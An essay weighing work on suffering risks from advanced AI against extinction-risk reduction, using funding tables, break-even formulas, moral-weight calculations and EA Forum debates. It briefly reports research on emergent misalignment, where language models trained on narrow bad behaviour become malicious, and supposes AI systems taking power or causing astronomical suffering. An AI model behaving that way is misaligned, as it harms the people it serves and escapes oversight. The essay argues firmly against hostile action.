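That doesn't make s-risks uniquely neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that many other risks from AI also have tens of people working on them. Headcounts alone therefore won't help someone who wants an uncrowded problem much in choosing between these risks.

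The differences in money are larger:

| Problem | Annual funding | Multiple of the two s-risk budgets |
|---|---|---|
| S-risks (the two organisations above) | $2.1 million | 1 |
| Ending factory farming (philanthropy) | $400 million | 190 |
| Pandemic prevention (philanthropy) | $1 billion | 470 |
| Climate change (philanthropy, 2024) | $6–10 billion | 2,800–4,700 |

Comparing two organisations with whole fields is slightly unfair. But even if s-risks received five times as much money as the table includes, philanthropists would still spend nearly 40 times as much on ending factory farming.

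### The 80,000 Hours ranking

In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed s-risks on its website under "emerging priorities", along with space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Its "core problems" included loss of control of AI, engineered pandemics and climate change. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* describes emerging priorities as more speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. The organisation thinks some could be the best option for people particularly well placed to work on them.

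The ranking is a judgement about where more people would do the most good, so it doesn't measure neglectedness. Climate change, for example, is a core problem despite receiving billions in funding. 80,000 Hours places s-risks outside the core problems, but it regards even the problems near the bottom of its list as far more pressing than most of what people work on.

It rates work on s-risks as "sometimes recommended" in a profile it calls exploratory. It thinks such work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems. Someone who already has a promising project therefore has less reason to be put off by the ranking than someone who hopes to find one.

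### Counting indirect effort

Daniel says s-risks are clearly not totally neglected, because some work on AI safety and policy also reduces them. How much this matters depends on what share of the 1,000 people working on alignment and control we count as helping to reduce s-risks. The ratios below assume that 50 people work on s-risks directly, and that each person counted from alignment and control does as much to reduce s-risks as one of those 50.

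| Share of the 1,000 counted | Effective number working on s-risks | Ratio of 1,000 to that number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 |
| 1% | 60 | 17 |
| 10% | 150 | 7 |
| 50% | 550 | 1.8 |
| All | 1,050 | 1.0 |

Counting a tenth of them triples the effective size of the field and cuts the ratio from 20 to about 7. A tenth could mean 100 people whose work is fully relevant, or 1,000 people whose work is a tenth as relevant. If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness then gives an extra person working on s-risks a sevenfold advantage instead of a twentyfold one. On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, the advantage falls from 2.6 points to 1.6. Both are within the three points that 80,000 Hours treats as a close call, so neglectedness alone can't settle the comparison with alignment, even without counting indirect effort.

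Nobody has measured what share of the work on extinction risks also reduces suffering risks. 80,000 Hours says that only some work on AI risk seems directly relevant, such as research on how AI systems interact with each other and on preventing design mistakes from having extremely bad results. Work on other extinction risks may add almost nothing. Daniel gives the examples of disaster shelters and pandemic prevention, which make humanity more likely to survive but hardly affect how much suffering there is if it does. Most of the $1 billion for pandemic prevention therefore shouldn't count as spending on suffering risks.

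Money for farmed animals is harder to classify. If 1 per cent of the $400 million also made people less likely to mistreat digital minds, that would be $4 million a year, nearly twice the two s-risk budgets combined. But there is only weak evidence that animal welfare campaigns have this effect, so the right share might be close to zero.

Indirect effort can also grow quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which language models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour become malicious more generally. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed it up. Their work helps with the problem, but it also makes another researcher on the topic less necessary.

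Other topics may still have almost no one working on them. Suppose the 50 direct workers are split evenly between studying malicious behaviour in AI systems and studying bargaining between AI systems, and all 100 indirect workers study malicious behaviour. One more person would then add 4 per cent to the work on bargaining but only 0.8 per cent to the work on malicious behaviour. An average for the whole field would hide this difference. Daniel expects the best neglected opportunities to be in work that reduces s-risks but not other existential risks, since people who work on the other risks have little reason to do it.

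Some alignment research might increase s-risks, for example by making near misses more likely. That effect belongs in the estimate of how large the risk is. It isn't a reason to subtract those researchers from the headcount, because their work doesn't give the next person more good opportunities.

### Why so few people work on s-risks

A small field is a good one to enter if whatever keeps other people out doesn't also make the work less useful.

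S-risks are probably neglected partly because they sound strange, as Daniel worried. People who stay away out of embarrassment do so without evidence that the work would fail, so this kind of neglect is a reason for others to enter. It is a better reason to do research than to attempt persuasion, because researchers can study bargaining between AI systems without convincing the public, while a safeguard is useless if the companies that must install it find the idea ridiculous.

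The subject is also unpleasant. People who work on it think about torture for a living, and if they succeed they will probably never see any result, because success means that something doesn't happen. This too leaves good opportunities for those who can tolerate it. They should still take the strain on themselves into account, since someone who burns out after a year achieves less than you would expect from counting staff. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists staff retention among its main risks, but any small charity might do the same, and there is no evidence that the subject drove anyone away.

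The association of s-risks with minority moral views is a more complicated reason for neglect. Daniel's organisation was committed to suffering-focused ethics, and the Center for Reducing Suffering promotes it. If outsiders stay away because they care less about preventing suffering than about creating a flourishing future, people with suffering-focused views can expect good opportunities to remain. Someone who shares the outsiders' values benefits equally from the uncrowded field, but has less reason to think that others have underestimated its importance. Some outsiders may instead assume that s-risks matter only to people with suffering-focused views. If Daniel is right that all plausible moral views count severe suffering as bad, that assumption is mistaken and leaves opportunities for everyone.

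Suffering risks may be neglected because people have correctly judged that little can be done about them, and this is the explanation that should worry a newcomer most. Some evidence supports it. 80,000 Hours has looked for high-impact opportunities and knows of relatively few, and the Center on Long-Term Risk names uncertainty about the most promising research directions as a key risk to its own work. However, neither has concluded that the problem is hopeless, and a brief search that finds few opportunities is weaker evidence than a long one.

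A shortage of places also keeps the field small. The Center's 2025 summer fellowship received a record number of applications but took only four people, partly to give each good supervision. An experienced researcher who can supervise others may therefore add much more than one fiftieth to the field, while another junior applicant may take a place that someone else would have filled. Since 2020 the Center has had 65 summer fellows, of whom three are now on its staff and two are affiliates. The other 60 include Michael Aird, who built the spreadsheet of existential risk estimates. With so few jobs available, we can't infer that these 60 decided the work was pointless.

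We can weight the two explanations by how likely each one is. Suppose s-risks are as tractable as alignment if people stay away because of strangeness, but only a hundredth as tractable if people stay away because they have correctly judged that little can be done. Suppose also that solving either problem would do the same amount of good. Someone who gives each explanation a 50 per cent chance should roughly halve the advantage s-risks get from neglectedness, from 7 to 3.4. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in the pessimistic explanation should cut it to about 0.7, which makes alignment the better choice. If we don't count indirect effort, the same 90 per cent confidence would leave s-risks with an advantage of 2.2.

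## When reducing suffering risks outranks reducing extinction risk

Someone choosing between the two risks needs to know how much good the same extra resources, such as a year of research or $100,000, would do if spent on each.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a unit of work on suffering risks lowers the probability of a suffering catastrophe by d_s, and a unit of work on extinction lowers the probability of extinction by d_e. An empty future has a value of zero. V is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and D is the gap in value between that future and the catastrophe. Preventing extinction gains V on average, and preventing the catastrophe gains D. Work on suffering risks therefore does more good when

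d_s × D > d_e × V

If V is positive, this is the same as D / V > d_e / d_s.

For example, suppose extinction has a probability of 10 per cent and the catastrophe 0.1 per cent. A unit of work removes either one millionth of the extinction risk or 20 millionths of the suffering risk. The factor of 20 is how much more neglected suffering risks are than AI alignment and control, not counting indirect effort, and it assumes equal tractability. Then d_e is 1 in 10 million and d_s is 1 in 50 million. The ratio d_s / d_e is 0.2, so D must be more than five times V for reducing the suffering risk to take priority.

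D includes the loss of the good future as well as the suffering. If the catastrophe has a value of −C, then D is V + C, and D > 5V means that C > 4V. The catastrophe must therefore be more than four times as bad as the average future with survivors is good. For someone who thinks it would be only as bad as that future is good, D is 2V, and they should work on reducing extinction risk.

### How each criterion changes the result

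Each d is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the share of it that a unit of work removes. Changing one number at a time in the example gives these results:

| Change to the example | D must exceed | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5V | 4V |
| The catastrophe has a probability of 1% | 0.5V | 0 |
| The catastrophe has a probability of 0.01% | 50V | 49V |
| Extinction has a probability of 1% | 0.5V | 0 |
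| Indirect effort cuts the advantage from neglectedness from 20 to 7 | 14V | 13V |
| Suffering risks are 100 times less tractable | 500V | 499V |

In the rows where D must exceed only 0.5V, work on suffering risks takes priority whenever the catastrophe is worse than extinction, because D is then larger than V. A tenfold increase in the probability of the catastrophe is enough to lower the threshold in the first row to 0.5V, and nobody can estimate that probability to within a factor of ten.

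The numbers must all refer to the same catastrophe. If the catastrophe is defined as any future with far more suffering than there has been so far, its probability might be 50 per cent, but most such futures might be good overall, and D would be much smaller. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would consider a future with 99 splendid lives for every wretched one only about 2 per cent less valuable than a future in which every life was splendid. Multiplying the probability of this broad range of futures by the harm of a universe of agony would greatly exaggerate the case for working on suffering risks.

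### Weighing suffering against happiness

V and D both depend on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose the average future with survivors contains 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and the catastrophe contains 200 units of suffering and no happiness. Someone who counts a unit of suffering w times as much as a unit of happiness gets:

V = 100 − 10w

D = 100 − 10w + 200w = 100 + 190w

| Weight of suffering (w) | V | D | D / V | Better use of a unit of work, if D must exceed 5V |
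|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 290 | 3.2 | Extinction risk |
| 2 | 80 | 480 | 6 | Suffering risks |
| 5 | 50 | 1,050 | 21 | Suffering risks |
| 10 | 0 | 2,000 | – | Suffering risks |
| 20 | −100 | 3,900 | – | Suffering risks |

Giving suffering more weight makes the catastrophe worse and the ordinary future less good, so the ratio of the catastrophe's badness to the ordinary future's value rises quickly. Above a weight of about 1.7, reducing suffering risks takes priority. At 10, preventing extinction has no value, and above 10 it does harm on average.

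These two thresholds depend on different things. If the average future contained 1 unit of suffering instead of 10, the priority would still change at a weight of about 2, but V would remain positive up to a weight of 100. People can therefore agree that suffering risks come first and still disagree about whether humanity's survival is good. For someone who gives extreme suffering absolute priority, V is negative if they expect survival to increase such suffering at all.

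One argument for giving suffering extra weight is that simply adding up happiness and subtracting suffering has a disturbing consequence. It implies that a world where everyone is extremely happy can be worse than a world where billions of people live in agony, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion.

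Giving suffering a moderately higher weight doesn't avoid the conclusion that enough barely good lives can make up for agony. If suffering counts 20 times as much, it takes 20 times as many of those lives. A view on which no amount of mild happiness can make up for agony does avoid this conclusion, but a strict version has the odd consequence that a mediocre world without agony is better than a nearly perfect one with a minute chance that a single person will experience it.

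Both sides can also offer psychological explanations for the other's intuitions. People can't really imagine 10 quadrillion happy lives, so they may undervalue them when comparing them with one vivid case of torture. But evolution favours creatures that want to go on living even when life is painful, and most people would prefer to believe that a great future is worth the suffering it contains. These explanations are plausible, but we can't use them to determine which intuition is correct.

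Many people feel that the worst pain is more intense than the best pleasure. Evolution might explain this. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, while no animal is tempted to give itself unlimited pain, so natural selection may have limited pleasure more than pain. The designers of digital minds could remove that limit, and the best experiences might then match the worst in intensity. Alternatively, suffering may have an urgency that even the most intense happiness lacks. Nobody has experienced either extreme, so even a person who is confident about trade-offs in their own life should be unsure how to weigh suffering against happiness in the far future.

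### Views without a single weight

Some moral views don't fit the table. DiGiovanni describes one called the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. People who hold it may still care a great deal about making existing people happy.

On this view, the main reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone alive, which is a strong reason. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts 7.6 billion premature deaths and argues that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be very cost-effective. But a catastrophe with 10¹⁵ victims would have about 130,000 times as many, so if each victim's fate were as bad as a premature death, work on suffering risks would take priority unless d_e was more than 130,000 times d_s. Under the Asymmetry, the miserable people who would live in an ordinary future also count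 against survival. If survival led to more than 7.6 billion of them on average, and each of their lives were as bad as a premature death, V would be negative.

DiGiovanni also mentions the common belief that extra happy lives matter less when there are already many, while an extra miserable life is just as bad however many there are. Suppose the value of happiness grows with the square root of the population and the harm of suffering grows in proportion to it. If a small civilisation has happiness worth 100 and suffering worth −5, its net value is 95. If its population becomes a thousand times larger and the share of miserable people stays the same, its happiness is worth about 3,160 and its suffering −5,000, so growth alone has brought its net value down to about −1,840.

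Some reasons to prevent extinction may not depend on how happy future people are. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes a recent argument that humanity's existence has value in itself. If so, V is higher, but D doesn't change as long as humanity also exists in the catastrophe, because the extra value is then on both sides of the gap. With a weight of 2 in the table, adding 40 units for humanity's existence raises V from 80 to 120 and lowers D / V from 6 to 4. Preventing extinction then becomes the better choice, even for someone who hasn't changed their mind about suffering.

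### Whether humanity's survival is good on average

The Sentience Institute points out that prioritising extinction risk assumes that survival and the settlement of space have a highly positive expected value. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) defends the weaker claim that reducing extinction risk does more good than harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our descendants will probably have values we would endorse if we had more time to think, and the technology to act on them. Few people want others to suffer, and many want them to be happy. Our descendants might also relieve suffering on other planets, or settle regions that a crueller civilisation would otherwise take. Work to prevent extinction also tends to prevent smaller catastrophes and promote international cooperation. They limit their conclusion to extinction from causes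 other than AI.

Even if they are right, V may be positive but too small to make extinction the first priority. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 5 in the table thinks survival is good, but at that weight D is still 21 times V.

Pilz, Bergman and colleagues responded with reasons why reducing extinction risk could be negative in expectation, and also recommended a critique by DiGiovanni. One reason for doubt is that well-meaning people can still cause suffering. People who love life, for example, may want to fill the galaxy with it, including animals that starve or get eaten. Groups that want to expand will also tend to control more of the future than groups that don't, whether or not their members are happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a good case that future people will be better at getting what they want, but whether this prevents suffering depends on how much those people want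 to prevent it.

The argument about other civilisations requires the same kind of comparison as Tomasik's estimate, and nobody can make it with confidence. If there is a 20 per cent chance that aliens would settle the same region after humans died out, human survival reduces expected suffering only if the aliens would cause more than five times as much suffering as humans would. They would probably arrive later and reach less of the universe, so their settlements would have to be even worse for their size.

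The benefits of international cooperation are more certain, but they are not a reason to choose reducing extinction risk over other work that promotes cooperation. Research on preventing conflict between AI systems may also help countries cooperate, and people who mainly want cooperation can work on it directly.

### Catastrophes that humanity survives

A pandemic or nuclear war that kills most people is much more likely than one that kills everyone, and the survivors may eventually rebuild. So even someone with a negative V, who thinks extinction would prevent humanity from causing astronomical suffering, has less reason to see preventing these disasters as harmful.

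Suppose 90 per cent of such disasters end in recovery and 10 per cent in extinction. Suppose also that civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of causing a suffering catastrophe without a disaster, and a 2 per cent chance after recovering from a disaster, perhaps because the survivors are more violent or trust each other less. The disaster then raises the overall probability of a suffering catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per cent, so preventing it reduces both extinction risks and suffering risks. If the chance after recovery were only 1.05 per cent, the overall probability with a disaster would be 0.945 per cent, and preventing the disaster would slightly increase suffering risks.

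With these recovery odds, preventing the disaster reduces suffering risks if a rebuilt civilisation would be more than 11 per cent likelier than ours to cause a suffering catastrophe. Nobody knows whether it would be. Survivors might become crueller or more careful. They might also take longer to develop powerful AI because less oil and coal would be left to burn, and it is hard to foresee how that would affect arms races. A delay of a few thousand years would hardly reduce the size of a civilisation that lasted for billions of years, so the survivors' behaviour would matter more than the speed of their recovery.

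Most disaster prevention therefore seems neither to reduce nor to increase suffering risks much. This gives suffering-focused donors a reason to spend their money elsewhere, but not a good reason to object when others fund it.

### Moral uncertainty

A suffering-focused view can affect a person's decisions even if they aren't certain of it. DiGiovanni notes that, on several approaches to moral uncertainty, the best choice may be one that many plausible views support, even if it isn't the top choice on the view the person finds most likely. Severe suffering is bad on nearly all moral views, but these views differ on what makes a future good. That favours work on suffering risks, though the death of everyone alive would also be terrible on nearly all views.

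We can try to settle this by averaging across moral views. Suppose someone thinks suffering and happiness probably deserve equal weight, but gives some credence to the view that suffering deserves 20 times as much. Using V and D from the table above, the average D is more than five times the average V once that credence exceeds 3.5 per cent, so a small doubt about equal weighting is enough to make suffering risks the priority.

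That result assumes that a unit of happiness is equally valuable on both views, so the suffering-focused view treats suffering as 20 times worse than the other view does. We could just as well assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both, and that the suffering-focused view values happiness a twentieth as much as the other view does. For the suffering-focused view, V then changes from −100 to −5 and D from 3,900 to 195. The credence needed to change the priority rises from 3.5 to 42 per cent.

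Both calculations describe the same two moral views, and neither view provides a way to compare it with the other. Any claim that moral uncertainty clearly favours one risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of units. One way around this is to imagine a parliament where each view has seats in proportion to its credibility and the delegates bargain over the budget. Suffering-focused delegates with a tenth of the seats would probably get some funding for suffering risks, but they couldn't take the whole budget.

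### Keeping options open

Moral uncertainty may also be a reason to ensure humanity survives. Extinction is irreversible, but if people survive, they can spend centuries thinking about ethics before deciding whether to settle space. If they conclude that a vast civilisation would be bad, they can choose not to create one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a vast civilisation would be worth 100, and a 50 per cent chance that it would be worth −100. If future people settle space without finding out which value is correct, the expected value is zero. If they find out first, they can settle space only if the value is positive and otherwise stay small, which is worth about zero. The expected value then rises to about 50.

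Survival preserves the option of stopping later only if thoughtful people are in control and can still change course. DiGiovanni argues that in futures with suffering catastrophes, people with typical human values have usually lost control, as they have in extinction. An AI system might have taken power, or people might have settled distant stars before reflecting, leaving their descendants too far apart to coordinate. Humans or their successors would then still be alive but no longer able to stop.

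If there is only a 30 per cent chance that anyone can make the decision, that possibility contributes 0.3 × 50 = 15 units. The other 70 per cent of futures outweigh this benefit if their average value is below about −21. So the ability to reflect makes survival more valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that V is positive.

The argument is also weakest for the people it is meant to persuade. People who worry about suffering risks are mainly concerned about futures where nobody careful is in charge, and in those futures nobody will use the option. The argument still has some force, because careful people might have serious mistakes left to avoid and may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet. But preventing an irreversible bad future also keeps options open. Making it 1 percentage point likelier that careful people stay in control would do as much for moral reflection as making it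 1 percentage point likelier that such people exist at all.

### Work that affects both risks

Many projects change both probabilities, so it is better to calculate the total good they do:

d_e × V + d_s × D

The next table uses the example with a suffering weight of 2, so V is 80 and D is 480. The reductions in probability are in parts per 100 million.

| One unit of work on | d_e | d_s | Good done |
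|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 10 | 0 | 800 |
| Suffering risks only | 0 | 2 | 960 |
| AI safety that reduces both | 8 | 1 | 1,120 |
| AI safety that makes near misses more likely | 8 | −1 | 160 |

The third project is less effective against each risk than the specialised work but does the most good overall. The last is just as good at preventing extinction, but it raises suffering risks and does only a seventh as much good. In his Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel warns that a piece of AI safety work may be much more relevant to one risk than the other, so it isn't enough to know that a project is about AI safety.

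Some kinds of AI safety work should appeal to people with either priority. AI systems that let people correct them and agreements that slow down a race between developers both give people more time to notice mistakes that could lead to extinction or astronomical suffering. Near misses are more of a problem for designs that try to write human values into a powerful system at the first attempt, so suffering-focused researchers have a reason to prefer systems with more limited aims.

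Disaster shelters, at the other extreme, only make survival more likely, which also makes a suffering catastrophe more likely. In the original example, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and about one in 900 of the futures in which it survives is a suffering catastrophe. Shelters that raised the chance of survival to 91 per cent would raise the probability of the catastrophe by about 0.001 percentage points. V already includes this harm, because V is an average over all the futures in which humanity survives, so we shouldn't subtract the harm again.

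Work on suffering risks can make survival more valuable. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 1 per cent chance of one worth −5,000. The expected value of survival, V, is then 49. Halving the chance of the bad future raises V to 74.5, so every later reduction in extinction risk does about 50 per cent more good. People who care mainly about extinction therefore have a reason to want someone to work on suffering risks.

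Human extinction might not end the danger either, because an AI system that wiped out humanity might leave other beings to suffer, as in the example from 80,000 Hours. Extinction by AI would then have a negative expected value instead of zero, so preventing it would be worth more than V. For someone who gives suffering a weight of 10, preventing extinction by an asteroid gains nothing, but preventing extinction by AI gains 20 units if one such extinction in 100 leads to the catastrophe in the table of weights.

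The same person could gain much more if AI systems that killed everyone often went on to cause suffering, but then they couldn't put the probability of the suffering catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. If AI accounts for the whole 10 per cent extinction risk, and one in 100 of those extinctions leads to such suffering, the probability is already 0.1 per cent. A higher rate would push it above that.

### The debate about survival and quality

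In March 2025, the EA Forum, a discussion site used by many people in effective altruism, held a week of debate on whether extra work should go to making extinction less likely or to increasing the value of futures where humanity survives (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). The second option includes reducing suffering risks, but it also includes turning a good future into an excellent one.

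Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of survival, and the average future with survivors is worth 30 on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 100. Eliminating extinction risk would add 0.1 × 30 = 3 units. Making every future with survivors as good as possible would add 0.9 × 70 = 63 units, or 21 times as much. The gain is larger for any future that is worse than extinction, because its value starts below 0.

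The calculation covers only scale, and nobody expects to solve either problem completely. David Manheim, in one of the posts listed on the debate page, asks whether increasing the value of futures is tractable at all. Reducing extinction risk would still be the better choice if a year's work on it removed more than 21 times as large a share of the problem as a year's work on the shortfall in quality. Even if *Beyond Existential Risk* is right that people can substantially change the long-term future in other ways, it doesn't follow that they can do so with less effort.

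The answers in *Discussion Thread* depended heavily on V. One participant thought the value of the future if civilisation survives was positive, "but not robustly so". Another argued that since most people already want humanity to continue, effective altruists should focus on making sure the future isn't full of suffering. This argument from neglectedness assumes that people who want humanity to survive will act on that wish. Most people also want to avoid pandemics, but the world still wasn't well prepared for COVID.

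Some people questioned whether the debate was useful. The forum user jackva objected in *jackva's quick takes* that few interventions predictably affect only humanity's survival or only the quality of its future, and that publicly weighing extinction against other problems could alienate potential allies. The first objection is fair for AI safety, where much of the work may affect both. It is less convincing for a donor choosing between disaster shelters and research on threats between AI systems, because those projects have clearly different aims.

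The forum returned to a similar question the next year. Tremlett (2026), in *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*, asked readers to choose a subject for March. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* then considered how to word a debate about making AI go well for all sentient beings. The person who suggested the topic wanted to know whether direct work on that goal, such as work on AI and animals, does more good than conventional AI safety. Conventional work would cover most of the problem if AI that is good for humans would almost inevitably be good for animals and digital minds. But if humans could flourish while other beings suffered, conventional work would fail to address many of the futures that people who work on suffering risks want to prevent.

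This version of the question is easier to act on. A researcher can look at a particular safety method and ask who would still be harmed if it worked, instead of asking whether survival is good.

### Why a low value of survival doesn't justify hostile action

For someone who gives suffering a weight of 20, V is −100 in the example, so human extinction would be an improvement on average. Writers on suffering-focused ethics nevertheless deny that such a person should try to cause extinction or obstruct those who try to prevent it.

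Their practical reason is that an attempt to cause extinction would probably leave survivors, and a traumatised civilisation might be more likely to cause astronomical suffering. The attempt would also discredit concern for suffering. Only a few dozen people work on suffering risks, and a single violent act by someone who claimed to share their aims could destroy the trust they need to influence AI developers and governments.

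Another reason is that V is very uncertain. Its sign depends on disputed moral weights and on guesses about civilisations that don't exist. Someone who acted on a slightly negative estimate could make an enormous mistake and have no way to correct it. Ordinary morality also forbids mass killing so firmly that anyone who concludes it is justified should suspect an error in their reasoning.

The most fundamental reason is that morality involves more than producing the best total outcome. Other people have their own lives and plans, and most of them want humanity to continue. A person can think that preventing suffering is the most important form of altruism and still accept a duty not to override what everyone else wants. Most moral views that include such a duty distinguish harming people from choosing to help in another way, so they allow someone to work on suffering risks instead of extinction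 risks.

Cooperation can also produce more of what each side wants. DiGiovanni compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best individual choice leads to a worse result for both. Suppose a suffering-focused group and an extinction-focused group can each fund one of two projects. An aggressive project is worth 10 units to the group that funds it and −8 to the other. A considerate one is worth 9 to the group that funds it and 4 to the other. Whatever the other group does, each group gets 1 more unit by choosing the aggressive project. But if both choose it, each gets 2 units, compared with 13 if both choose the considerate one.

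The groups can reach the better result only if they trust each other to keep to it. Trust is easier when they meet often and can see what the other funds, as in a small research community. Daniel ended his 2017 talk by saying he expected people concerned with the far future to keep different priorities, and he encouraged them to compare what they know and agree on how to handle their disagreements.

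The way someone prevents suffering affects who will support it. Suppose a civilisation is likely to have 99 happy people for every one who suffers terribly. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might think it better to prevent the whole civilisation from existing, but almost everyone else would object. If the suffering has a specific cause, such as software that trains digital minds through pain, people with either view can support removing it. Suffering-focused donors would give up little by choosing such projects, and extinction-focused researchers could, in return, choose AI designs that are less likely to cause astronomical suffering when they fail.
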